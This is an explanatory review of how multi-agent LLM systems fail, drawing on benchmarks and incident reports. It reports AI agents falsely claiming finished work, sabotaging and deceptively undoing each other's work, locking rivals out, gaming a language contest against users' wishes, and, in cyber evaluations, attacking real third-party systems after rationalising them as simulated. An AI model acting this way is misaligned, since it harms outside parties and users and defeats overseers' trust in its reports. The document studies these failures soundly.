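The labels for this run are ignored input and incorrect verification. The right answer arrived and the first agent repeated it twice, so neither a more reliable channel nor full disclosure would have helped. The design relied on agents acting on the correct answers they receive. A program that compared 14 with 49 would at least have detected the disagreement.

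Larger samples suggest that teams fail mainly because they don't recover from mistakes. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* compares failed debates with 500 successful ones, 91.2% of which also contained at least one error. Reasoning errors occurred in 35% of both groups, but a wrong framing of the question persisted in 60% of the failed debates and only 8% of the successful ones. Giving agents access to retrieved evidence cut the failure rate on two sets of multi-step questions from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the team from three agents to seven brought no significant improvement.

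Cemri and colleagues also found failures in successful runs. Withheld information appeared only in failed runs, so they describe it as especially likely to derail a task. However, their percentages imply that it appeared in 2 of 38 failed runs and none of 22 successful ones. If withholding information had no effect, both cases would still fall among the failed runs 40% of the time.

### What the repairs gained

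To test whether better design would help, Cemri and colleagues changed two of the frameworks without changing the underlying models. On AG2, agents solved 200 mathematics problems. On ChatDev, they wrote 32 small programs, such as a chess game or a body-mass calculator, and also attempted HumanEval, a standard set of coding problems. The table gives success rates:

| Version | AG2 with GPT-4 | AG2 with GPT-4o | ChatDev, small programs | ChatDev, HumanEval |
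|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.75% | 84.25% | 25.0% | 89.6% |
| Rewritten prompts | 89.75% | 89.00% | 34.4% | 90.3% |
| New team structure | 85.50% | 88.83% | 40.6% | 91.5% |

For AG2, the rewritten prompt had a clearer layout and a verification section. The new structure had three specialised agents, and only the verifier could end the conversation. With GPT-4, the new structure brought no statistically significant gain, so a repair that works with one model may help little with another.

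The best-known result is a gain of 15.6 percentage points in ChatDev's success rate after a change to its structure. The original version passed work through fixed phases and then stopped. The new version sent work back for revision until the agent playing chief technology officer confirmed that the programmers had dealt with every review, up to a maximum number of rounds. The test used 32 programs, so the gain amounts to 13 successes instead of 8, a difference too small to rule out chance. Rewritten prompts raised the number from 8 to 11. The rewrite gave the chief executive the final say, added an instruction for the tester to look for edge cases, and redefined the other roles, so it is impossible to tell which change helped.

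Even the best version failed on 19 of the 32 programs, which the researchers had not chosen for their difficulty. In the new structure, the agent that decides when to stop still has to be able to recognise good work.

### Whether better models are enough

Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models alone will not fix these failures, because many come from the way the team is organised. Their own data support part of this. They ran each of the two software-company frameworks 100 times with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and 100 times with the much weaker CodeLlama-7b. The table gives the number of runs in which each failure occurred:

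| Failure | ChatDev, CodeLlama | ChatDev, Qwen | MetaGPT, CodeLlama | MetaGPT, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing the conversation history | 46 | 1 | 23 | 0 |
| Ignoring another agent's input | 42 | 2 | 40 | 12 |
| Repeating finished steps | 97 | 96 | 99 | 35 |
| Ending too early | 25 | 1 | 26 | 47 |
| Checking little or nothing | 67 | 16 | 55 | 51 |

With the better model, agents almost never lost the conversation history and ignored one another much less often. Repetition hardly changed in ChatDev but fell by almost two thirds in MetaGPT, so the framework matters as well as the model. In MetaGPT, poor checking barely declined, and more runs ended too early with the better model.

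The MAST dataset includes no models newer than early 2025. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram et al., 2026) reports on more than 2,500 recorded runs with 2026 models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. Each agent worked for a different person or organisation and had its own private files and tools. In some of the 488 scenarios the agents shared a goal, such as preparing a legal document together, and in others they negotiated against each other.

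Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent checked another agent's factual claim against a source. One agent, whose browser tool was switched off, reported that it had no web access, although it could have fetched pages with a script. Such false reports spread through a team, and the other agents stopped trying. In an antitrust case, an agent listed an expert's report and a data file as "not provided", although it had never contacted the agents that held them. Every agent could look up the others in a directory, but whether it contacted them depended mostly on whether the task named the holder of the missing documents.

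These runs show that recent models still make such mistakes, but not how often. Shekkizhar and colleagues claim only to show which failures occur, and they relied heavily on automated labels. Models have also clearly improved on at least one of the problems, since groups running on Claude Mythos 5 solved most of Anthropic's hidden profile tasks.

Consistency has improved more slowly. *Claw-Eval* (2026) tests single agents three times on each task. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 91.3% of the general tasks at least once, up from 80.8% for Opus 4.6, but it solved only 75.2% all three times, up from 70.8%. The rate of solving a task all three times matters more in a team where other agents build on the result. When a model failed a task all three times, the most common cause (21.9% of cases) was acting on an assumption without reading the data supplied.

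In the software-repair runs of *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), where agents could get advice from another model, verification failures were also common under every arrangement tested. Agents that did not choose when to consult the other model often ignored its advice.

The evidence therefore supports a narrower version of the conjecture. Better models lose less of the conversation and can share facts more reliably, but they don't dependably check one another's claims. Designers can have software do the checking instead. In the runs of Shekkizhar and colleagues, other agents' claims were checked only where the rules of the exchange enforced this. For example, one program automatically compared two results and rejected them when they differed.

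A good outcome score doesn't rule out a failure. In one scenario, two agents settled a dispute over poor service for $24,000 and passed all ten checks on the outcome. But the vendor's agent scored 4 out of 10 for conduct because it had disclosed confidential information about the cause of the fault.

### Reports of work that nobody finished

An orchestrator that delegates an action often learns the result only from the agent that was supposed to carry it out. In one MAST trace, an editing agent prepared a change to a function in Flask, a web-programming library, and reported that it had applied the change when it had not. The mistake became apparent when another agent ran a test and the function did not recognise its new setting.

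Agents can also misread an accurate report. In another run, an agent said that the output it had supplied was only an example, but the planner thanked it for running the test and proceeded as if the code had passed. This was a perception error by the planner, whereas the first run contains an execution error that the agent did not notice.

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, observed false reports outside a benchmark. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents that had email accounts, chat, stored files and command-line access. One researcher asked an agent called Ash, which ran on the model Kimi K2.5, to keep a fictional password secret, and later to delete the email about it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. After she approved a more drastic step, Ash reset its own email set-up and claimed that the secret was gone. Its owner opened the mailbox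 on the provider's website and found the email still there. Ash had cut off its own access to the mailbox without deleting anything. The next day, it published a post saying the drastic step had worked.

Another agent, asked to list all emails from the previous 12 hours, returned six. When the researcher asked it to cross-check, it returned 18. Shapira and colleagues report several cases in which an agent claimed to have completed a task but the state of the system contradicted it. They set out to show that such failures can happen, not to estimate how often, and they used an early version of the agent software that had many faults of its own. The problem still occurs with newer models. In a contract negotiation run by Shekkizhar and colleagues, one agent reported "Approved and filed", but the agent leading its team found no record of an approval.

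Inspecting the result directly, instead of trusting the report, works only if the check looks in the right place. If Ash had checked its own email program, the missing messages would have seemed to confirm the deletion. Only the provider's server could show whether the messages had been deleted, and the reset had removed Ash's access to it. A designer therefore has to decide in advance which record counts as the true state and make sure that something other than the acting agent can read it.

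### Plans that fail although every step succeeds

Inspecting results does not help if every action had the effect the agent reported. In *When Planning Fails Despite Correct Execution*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) study teams that carry out a plan perfectly but fail because the plan could never have reached the goal. Suppose a team needs to know how many people a company employed in 1998 and plans to search the company's website. Every page loads and the agents read each one accurately, but the site goes back only to 2005. Since no tool returns an error, the team may keep searching.

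Wang and colleagues describe this as a gap between two judgements of whether a plan $\pi$ can work. $J(\pi\mid I)$ is the planner's own judgement, given the information $I$ it has so far, and $E(\pi\mid\phi)$ is the judgement given all the facts $\phi$. Software that looks for execution errors misses this gap because it compares what an agent did with what it intended, and here the two are identical. The false assumption is that the planner knows enough to judge its own plan. New information may correct the planner's view, but it can also hide the earlier misjudgement, so the planner may repeat it later.

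Their repair uses three agents with different memories. The planner remembers steps whose results fell short, a diagnosing agent remembers steps that succeeded, and an executing agent remembers everything. Each agent $i$ gives every candidate plan $k$ a score $e_i(k)$ and predicts the scores the other two would give. The system then calculates

$$s_i(k)=\log e_i(k)-\log \bar e_{-i}(k),$$

where $\bar e_{-i}(k)$ is the average of the predicted scores. If an agent gives a plan 0.8 and predicts 0.8 from the others, the result is 0. If it predicts 0.4, the result is about 0.7, a sign that support for the plan depends on who is judging it. The system favours plans whose scores remain stable. It also records when its choice differs from the planner's own, and uses these records to guide later plans. Across six benchmarks, success rose by 9.75% on average.

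A plan can have a stable score and still be infeasible. If all three agents wrongly assume that the website goes back to 1998, they will agree on a high score, and agents running on the same model are likely to share such an assumption. The predictions may also add little variety, because each agent predicts another's score by adopting that agent's role but using its own memory, without access to what the other has learned. In this example, the team would do better to look up the earliest year the site covers before searching the rest of it.

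## Coding agents that do not know each other's tasks

Coding agents often work for different people. Two developers may each ask an agent to change the same codebase, with neither agent seeing the other's instructions. Both agents can then follow their instructions exactly and write changes that each work alone but fail when combined.

### Two features in one program

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies such conflicts with 652 tasks drawn from 12 open-source software libraries. Two agents each get a copy of the same code and a description of one new feature to add. Neither can see the other's copy or feature description, but they know about each other and can exchange messages at any time. A program then merges the two copies, and the pair succeeds only if the merged code passes the tests for both features. Khatua and colleagues checked in advance that the two features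 can coexist, but their own reference solutions conflict in 77% of tasks, so agents that ignore each other will often write conflicting code.

For comparison, a single agent built both features:

| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% |

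In a later version of the paper, Khatua and colleagues report that the best models still failed about half the time on tasks where each agent could build its own feature alone, so weak coding doesn't explain the gap. Pairs of human developers solved nine tasks in ten under the same constraints, while agents solved three in ten, so this work can be divided successfully.

On 46 of the tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is likely simply because more features have to work. If two features both work 68.6% of the time and succeed independently, each works 83% of the time, and four would all work 47% of the time. The measured 30.0% is well below that, which suggests that the extra agents also interfered with one another, although 46 tasks are a small sample.

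Letting the agents message each other helped little. With GPT-5, the agents solved 14% of tasks without messages and 20% with them when their work was combined by a plain merge. Once software had resolved the simple conflicts, the success rate was 28% in both cases. The agents used messages to agree on who would edit which lines, but they often failed to agree on what the code should do. One pair divided the lines cleanly and still failed because the agents had never discussed which parameter values to use. The prompt may have encouraged this focus on lines, since it contained repeated instructions to name exact line ranges and avoid merge conflicts, but little about whether the agents' designs would fit together. However, Khatua and colleagues found that rewriting the prompt brought only marginal gains.

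### Wrong expectations about a partner's work

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find out why the pairs failed. In 42% of them, one agent had clearly described its work and the other acted as if that work did not exist. For example, one agent said it would call a function its partner was writing, and the partner said where it would insert the related code. The merge still failed because the first agent wrote its part as though the partner's code would not be there.

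Another 32% of the failures involved broken commitments. In one case, an agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had finished, but the merged code did not contain it. Its partner had relied on the report and could not inspect the first agent's branch. In the remaining 26%, the agents failed to exchange the information they needed. For example, one agent asked which approach the other preferred and got no answer.

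Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) quotes an exchange in which one agent warned its partner that adding a certain section to both branches would cause a conflict. Despite the warning, the partner replied that it would add the complete section, including the first agent's part, and did so.

The failures have partial observability in common, and Khatua and colleagues suggest that training makes agents worse at coping with it. Developers train models to distrust claims they cannot check. This is sensible when a user may be trying to mislead them, but an agent on a separate branch has to rely on such claims. The experiment did not test this hypothesis, and it fits the expectation failures better than the broken commitments, in which the partner trusted a false report.

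Agents need to trust each other less when they share details that can be checked, such as the exact name and inputs of a function. *AECP* (2026) extends this with a protocol that records commitments and checks each agent's code against them. This check would catch the missing lines in the second example. It would help less with the pair that never discussed parameter values, because those agents had made no commitment about those values.

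### Agents that do not know they have company

Unlike the *CooperBench* agents, those in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) did not know about each other. They also used newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8. Some of the tasks are contradictory, meaning that both agents need to change the same code in incompatible ways. For example, one developer wants a list sorted ignoring capitalization, and another wants an option to sort it in descending order. Each agent replaces the same line, although a single line could do both jobs. Other tasks are complementary. For example, one agent writes a function that returns a list, and the other writes code that expects a different format.

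The table gives Claude Opus 4.8's success rates on 50 contradictory and 35 complementary tasks:

| Arrangement | Contradictory | Complementary |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both tasks | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% |
| Two at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two at once, aware of each other | 26% | 60% |
| Two at once, with messages | 20% | 63% |
| Two at once, with messages and each other's task | 56% | 83% |

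Six other combinations of model and software showed the same pattern. Their average success on contradictory tasks fell from 60% with one agent to 19% with two unaware agents. Mediratta and colleagues selected tasks that require coordination, so these figures do not measure how often such conflicts arise in ordinary work.

Telling an agent its partner's task made a large difference, while telling it only that it had a partner made no statistically significant difference. This was true even though agents that were able to send messages could have told each other their tasks. As in the hidden-profile experiments, supplying the information worked better than leaving agents to ask for it. Agents that knew both tasks usually decided which of them would own the disputed code, and conflicts fell from 67% of runs to 18%.

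Timing explains part of the difference. Agents sent messages early but read them late, so recipients saw only 21% to 23% of messages before their first edit and left about a third unread. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) similarly points out that software for detecting overlapping edits warns an agent only after it has made the edit and has to clean up. The paper therefore treats coordination as a scheduling problem to be solved before any agent starts, which requires a scheduler that knows all the tasks.

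Letting the agents work in turn recovered most of the lost performance with almost the same number of tokens, but it makes every agent wait for the one before it. Unexpectedly, the second agent overwrote the first agent's work in 30% of handovers when it could see the history of the first agent's edits as well as the current code, compared with 15% without the history. The recorded runs suggest that this happened because the history showed the first agent's edits but not its task. An agent that saw someone else's recent edit tended to compare the edit with its own task, treat it as a mistake and replace it. Without the history, it sometimes accepted the same code as part of the program and extended it.

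Missing information may be only part of the problem. *The Specification Gap* (2026) separates two ways that splitting a piece of code between agents can reduce success. Hiding the part that sets up the shared data lowered success by 11 to 15 percentage points. Dividing the work between two agents that leaned towards different data structures lowered it by 16 to 20 points. Even fully informed agents can make different choices, as in the coin game when each agent followed a different winning plan.

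### Swarms that build a game

Anthropic tested larger groups in August 2026. Swarms of 10 to 80 agents, each with its own virtual machine, had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game for web browsers. The agents shared a forum and a code repository. They proposed changes to the game by submitting pull requests, which someone then had to merge into the main version.

With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, the share of pull requests that were merged fell steeply as the number of agents grew. At 80 agents, the two models opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively but merged few of them, because the pull requests often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. The newer Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Sonnet 5 merged most of theirs. Anthropic gives the exact shares only in charts. Telling the agents which kinds of team to form, or appointing one of them chief executive, made little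 difference.

A high merge rate can mean that agents work together well or that they stay out of each other's way. To tell these apart, Anthropic measured how much of each file other agents had written, and averaged this over an agent's files in proportion to how much of each file the agent had written itself. An agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another would score

$$0.9\times0.1+0.1\times0.9=0.18.$$

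An agent that never works on a file containing anyone else's code scores 0. The typical Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview agent scored low because it was almost the sole owner of its files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with relatively high sharing.

Putting work in separate files is a reasonable way to avoid conflicts, and the successful pairs in *CooperBench* sometimes did this, but it prevents only clashes over the same lines. A game's combat system and inventory still need the same definition of a sword. Neither measure captured whether the parts fitted together, and every model produced poor games, which ran at a speed unsuited to people and had interfaces that were almost impossible to understand. Anthropic attributes this partly to the models' poor taste in games, so the experiment gives little evidence on whether more sharing would have produced a better one.

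### Three agents with incompatible instructions

In a second experiment, Anthropic gave three copies of one model goals that could not all be met, whereas the game-building agents had shared a goal. It based the experiment on behaviour it had seen in real deployments. Each copy had to rewrite the server side of the same application in a different programming language, and at first none knew about the others. The copies had four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model.

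With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They undid and sabotaged one another's work with increasingly aggressive and sometimes deceptive methods, while protecting their own. Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended:

- **Force:** one agent shut the others out of the system.
- **Passivity:** all but one agent refused to continue.
- **Truce:** all the agents agreed on a way to end the conflict.
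- **Unsettled:** the conflict was still going on after four hours.

With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Anthropic shows the other proportions only in a chart. Conflicts between Opus 4.8 or Mythos agents mostly ended within two hours.

The 98% figure covers only how the episodes ended. In some episodes, a Mythos agent first won by force, then reversed what it had done and agreed to a truce. Anthropic notes that its most capable models were often able to shut the others out before settling the conflict constructively. On a live system, even a short lockout could do damage that remains after the conflict is settled.

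The agents' mistaken belief that others were hostile is understandable given what each could see. An agent installs its version of the program and later finds another version in its place. A saboteur might have replaced it, but so might a colleague with different instructions. Both explanations predict the same observation, so it does not favor either one.

Retaliation then looks like stronger evidence of hostility than it is. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 10% chance that another agent is hostile and blocks it as a precaution, and the other fights back. If the first agent assumes that a hostile opponent would fight back 90% of the time and a well-meaning one only 10%, its estimate rises to 50%, and after a second exchange to 90%. But a well-meaning agent that believes it is under attack also fights back. If the first agent had assumed that both kinds were equally likely to do so, neither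 exchange would have changed its estimate. Contrite tit-for-tat fails for the same reason when players misread moves.

Anthropic similarly attributes the worst escalation, by Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, to their repeated failure to consider what the other agents were trying to do. In many episodes that ended well, the agents recognised that their instructions conflicted, left notes for one another, removed the obstructions they had created and asked for a human to step in. Anthropic also thinks agents need the judgement to stop when instructions conflict, which is in tension with training them to overcome obstacles alone.

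The three tasks remain incompatible even after a truce. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language performed best. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but still favour Rust. It won, and the other two conceded and abandoned what their users had asked for. Agents can therefore make peace by sacrificing the interests of users they never consulted. A designer could prevent much of the fighting more easily by giving no agent the power to shut out the others, and by having the system show who is changing a program and on whose instructions.

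### One agent with the whole history, or several

Engineers disagree about whether to avoid such conflicts by using a single agent. Yan (2025), who works at Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, argues for one in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. He imagines a team of agents copying the mobile game Flappy Bird. One agent builds a background that belongs in Super Mario, and another builds a bird that moves in the wrong way. Even if both agents see the original request, they can still choose different visual styles. Yan argues that every action contains unstated decisions, so each agent should see the full record of what the others have done. A single agent that works through the task in order has that record automatically. When the record grows too long, another model can condense it, though Yan says this is hard to do well.

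The tests by Khatua and by Mediratta support him, since one agent with both tasks beat two parallel agents almost everywhere. The advice is less helpful when a task involves more material than one agent can read. Anthropic made that argument for the research system it described the same month, in which an orchestrator has several agents search in parallel. theaiengineer's *How Anthropic Built Multi-Agent Deep Research* reports that the system scored 90.2% higher than a single Claude Opus 4 agent on Anthropic's internal test and used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat. Token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance, so much of the gain may have come from extra computation. In the scaling study, where teams and single agents had equal budgets, centralised teams gained almost nothing on web research.

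Better evidence for dividing work comes from searches whose parts barely depend on one another. If one agent overlooks something, the others' findings are still valid. In August 2026, Anthropic had 45 agents with a shared forum look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Running on Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while separate agents assigned to fixed parts of the code found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the flaws found by the agents with the forum lay outside the areas assigned to the separate agents. Inside those areas, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets of results.

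The two companies disagreed less in 2025 than Yan's title suggests. Anthropic cautioned that most coding tasks offer less parallel work than research does, and that teams of agents are poorly suited to tasks where every agent needs the same context. Its research agents also mostly read, and duplicated reading wastes some effort, but agents that rewrite the same function may destroy each other's work.

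Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, adopts this distinction. He now supports teams in which several agents contribute ideas but only one writes. By Cognition's own count, a second agent that reviews Devin's code finds an average of two bugs per pull request, about 58% of them severe. The count excludes bugs that both agents missed. The reviewer works best when it has seen none of the coding agent's history, which qualifies Yan's earlier advice to share everything. A reviewer that doesn't know why the coder made a choice is freer to question it, and a shorter history gives it less to keep track of. Yan expects little shared bias between two copies of a model, but research on correlated errors gives reason to doubt this.

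Cognition has also moved towards orchestration. A managing Devin can now divide a large job among other Devins that each work in isolation, and Cognition says the manager can read their full records to see where they got stuck. Yan reports that managers tended to assume the other agents knew what the managers knew, and gave overly detailed instructions about code the managers had not studied. He still considers swarms of freely negotiating agents "mostly a distraction".

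Mediratta and colleagues found that an orchestrator that knew both tasks and gave each to a separate agent came close to matching a single agent given both. With Claude Opus 4.8, the orchestrator succeeded on 58% of contradictory tasks and 77% of complementary ones, compared with 62% and 86% for the single agent. Both arrangements require one agent to receive every request before work begins. Mediratta and colleagues consider this impractical for a codebase with thousands of contributors, because the central agent would become a bottleneck. Contributors from competing companies might also refuse to tell it their plans.

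### Delegation to agents with goals of their own

Sharing context relies on agents using it for the common good. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) question whether they will in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*. In economics, a principal is someone who delegates work to an agent that knows more about the work and may want something different. The principal may be unable to see what the agent knows (hidden information) or what it does (hidden action). Agency loss is the resulting difference between what the principal wanted and what they get.

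An orchestrator similarly does not see everything the other agents have read and cannot interpret the parameters that produce their behaviour, and their explanations may not reflect how they reached an answer. Rauba and colleagues cite experiments in which language models deceived people or pursued goals that nobody had given them, such as avoiding replacement. If the agents below an orchestrator behave this way, asking them to share more will not help, because they may share selectively.

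Economists respond by changing the rules so that the agent gains from doing what the principal wants. In an example from the paper, a mine owner cannot see whether a worker makes an effort. Effort raises the chance of finding gold from one third to two thirds. A find earns the owner 2,000 and a failure 500. With a fixed wage the worker has no reason to try, and the owner expects 1,000. A bonus $w$, paid only for a find, makes effort worthwhile if

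$$\tfrac23w-c\ \ge\ \tfrac13w,\qquad\text{or}\qquad w\ge3c,$$

where $c$ is what the effort costs the worker. If a bonus of 100 is enough, the owner expects about 1,433.

This remedy assumes that the owner knows what the worker values, and it is unclear what would serve as a bonus for a language model whose goals its developers did not intend. Rauba and colleagues also discuss monitoring and screening, which depend less on that knowledge and would help even when no agent has a hidden goal. The *CooperBench* agent that reported a missing check as finished had no apparent reason to deceive its partner. A test of the merged code could have exposed its mistake, which a reward for success would not have corrected.

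The theory, at least in this simple form, fits the three agents that rewrote one program even less well. Each tried hard to follow its instructions, so the agency loss was small until the agents began to concede. The instructions conflicted, and no contract between one user and one agent could have resolved that, because somebody with authority over the program had to choose its language.

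## A test network that was connected to the internet

In Anthropic's rewriting experiment, agents misjudged one another's motives. In incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026, a developer, its contractor and several models all wrongly believed that a test network was sealed off from the internet.

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests how well it can attack computer systems. A common test is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model is given a fictional scenario and must retrieve secret information, the flag, from another machine on the network. Irregular, a company that builds such tests, supplied the networks in these incidents. The models ran without the filters that block cyberattacks in released products, because the filters would have hidden what the models could do.

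Anthropic began reviewing past tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed an incident. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes the OpenAI incident, in which agents meant to work in isolation from one another had communicated. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review covered 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems. These runs affected three organisations. Anthropic had reached two of them by 30 July, and neither had noticed anything.

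The review missed a seventh run, from January, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it in August while collecting records for an outside investigation. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and reported in September that it had found no other cases as serious.

### One false belief, several believers

Anthropic believed that the network had no internet connection and told the models so in its prompts. It blames a misunderstanding with Irregular and says that neither company knew about the connection until the review. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* also describes the access as unintentional, but argues that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access. Neither company explains what it thought the other had agreed to.

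Irregular also wrongly believed that the name of a fictional company in one scenario belonged to nobody. Its engineers normally check whether a name is taken before choosing it, but they missed a little-known domain.

The models believed the network was sealed because they were told so in the prompt, which only repeated what Anthropic believed. That they agreed with Anthropic was therefore no evidence that it was sealed. The prompts also set no limits on where to look for the flag. Irregular says that in the scenario with the unlucky name, the instructions gave the target's internal addresses. Those addresses gave the model a place to start but did not limit its search.

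### How the models interpreted the evidence

All four models had been told that they had no internet access, and each met evidence that the systems in front of it were real:

| Model | Evidence | Interpretation | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A live website with real users | A real company that was part of the exercise | No run stopped because the company was real |
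| Claude Mythos 5 | Genuine security certificates; outside systems that reacted to its actions | An elaborate simulation | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Genuine certificates; later, a real company's name | A sealed replica of the internet | It stopped after recognising the company |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Machines with no clear link to the exercise | Part of the exercise | It used up its budget |

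Opus 4.7 knew that the company was real but wrongly believed that it had permission to target it. The model assumed that the organisers had included the company in the test, because the name matched and the network could reach it. Anthropic tested this by restarting the model from points in the recorded run after editing what it saw. Without edits, the model acted against the company's site in about 69% of continuations. Adding a record showing that the business was years old barely changed the rate, to 67%. A banner prohibiting access lowered it to 23%, and most of the remaining cases involved reading pages or data. A note from the operator forbidding access lowered it to zero.

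Mythos 5 uploaded a harmful software package to a public registry. Early in the run, the model wrote in its reasoning that this would be a real attack, and "NOT okay", if the registry were real. It then decided that the registry was simulated, partly because it did not recognise the issuers of the security certificates and partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. The certificates were genuine and the year was correct. The date probably looked staged because the model's training data ended earlier. When 15 outside systems installed the package, the model took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

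The test environment automatically shut down the internal research model's target after 24 hours. The model then tested whether the internet it could reach was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. In its July account, Anthropic treated the model's later decision to stop as an encouraging sign. However, when Anthropic restarted the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of continuations. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping the attack in each block of ten actions, it would have stopped within 100 actions 43% of the time. If it instead kept continuing for the same reasons, it might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

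The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task. The command to give up did not work because Anthropic had misconfigured it. The model tried to give up seven more times over the run but kept working. During the run, it also entered a third party's system, which it treated as part of the exercise.

### Why realistic details were weak evidence

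Bayes' rule shows how far a new observation $E$ should move a model between two hypotheses, that its surroundings are simulated ($S$) or real ($R$):

$$\frac{P(S\mid E)}{P(R\mid E)}=\frac{P(S)}{P(R)}\times\frac{P(E\mid S)}{P(E\mid R)}.$$

The first factor on the right is the prior odds. They were high because the prompt described a simulation, and perhaps also because many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations. The second factor compares how well the two hypotheses predict the observation. Designers of security tests include realistic details, so this factor is close to 1 for many details that look real.

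Suppose the prior odds are 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and that a certain kind of realistic detail appears 90% of the time on the real internet and 60% of the time in a good test network. Each such detail multiplies the odds by 2/3. After five independent details the odds are 13 to 1, so the model should still be 93% sure that it is in a simulation. A model that started at even odds would be 88% sure after the same five details that its surroundings were real. In a crude test network, where such details appeared only 9% of the time, two of them would bring odds of 99 to 1 down to about even.

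The details may also not be independent. If one simulation in 20 were a perfect replica of the internet, no number of realistic details could rule those replicas out, and the odds in favor of a simulation could never fall below about 5 to 1. But the internal research model's hypothesis required a copy of the entire internet, which is much less plausible. If only one simulation in 100,000 were a perfect replica, enough realistic details would raise the probability that the model's surroundings were real to about 99.9%.

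A firm prior can therefore make a wrong conclusion excusable, but it doesn't change which hypothesis a piece of evidence supports. To check whether Mythos 5 had misread the evidence, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each output from the run without its context. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly described only 1% that way during the run. This comparison probably overstates the bias, because the copies had not been told about a simulation and a model that calls an output simulated may be stating its overall view rather than assessing that output. The figures for the internal research model are more informative, since it was deliberately sorting the evidence at the time. It counted 31% of its observations as signs of a real system and 38% as signs of a simulation, whereas a separate copy counted 66% as signs of a real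 system.

Even an honest belief in a simulation would not settle whether to act. Let $p$ be the probability that the target is real, $G$ the value of progress in the exercise and $H$ the harm of attacking a real system. Acting is worthwhile only if

$$(1-p)G>pH,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p<\frac{G}{G+H}.$$

If the harm is 100 times the gain, $p$ must be below about 1%. In one follow-up test, Mythos 5 reasoned that the attack would be wrong on the real internet. Anthropic immediately asked it for $p$, and it answered 5%. When Anthropic asked why it was going ahead anyway, the model called the 5% a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1–2% or less. Across all the cases where the model admitted some chance of real harm and Anthropic asked why it was going ahead, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions 7% of the time.

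### Operational failure or misalignment

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. There is a good case for this. The models had received false information, and their task was to attack a system. Anthropic found no sign that any model pursued a goal of its own or tried to hide what it did. A sealed network would have prevented all seven runs from doing harm. Clear information also changed what the models did. When Anthropic added a line to the record stating that a host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do so. The internal research model always gave up soon after losing its target if the instructions offered a way to end the task without penalty.

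But less explicit evidence changed what Mythos 5 wrote without changing what it did. When it was about to commit to the upload, it acknowledged that the target might be real in about 11% of continuations without signs of a real system and 88% with them. It went ahead about 45% of the time in both cases. If it had gone ahead because it wrongly believed the target wasn't real, weakening that belief should have made it go ahead less often.

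Other models also behaved differently when given the same false information. When restarted from Mythos 5's decision point, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 declined to take the next step every time, while Mythos 5 declined about 23% of the time. The newer models weren't always better. Opus 5 almost never declined at the corresponding point in the internal research model's run. These tests covered a single step and began from another model's work, so they are weak evidence of how a model would behave if it started the task itself.

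The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, deliberately gave models internet access in one set of tests, so their behavior is harder to explain by a false claim about the network. The AI Incident Database lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in those tests, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Many reportedly involved attempts to deceive real developers. The institute contained the activity, and nobody identified any resulting harm.

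Anthropic changed its assessment in September. It now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness as well as to the open connection, and it regrets making strong claims about what the models believed based on what they wrote. It also disclosed that it had trained a version of Mythos 5 with exercises that reward a model for stopping at a legitimate obstacle. It released a version trained without those exercises because employees found it more usable. Anthropic now considers that choice a mistake that probably made the model's behaviour worse.

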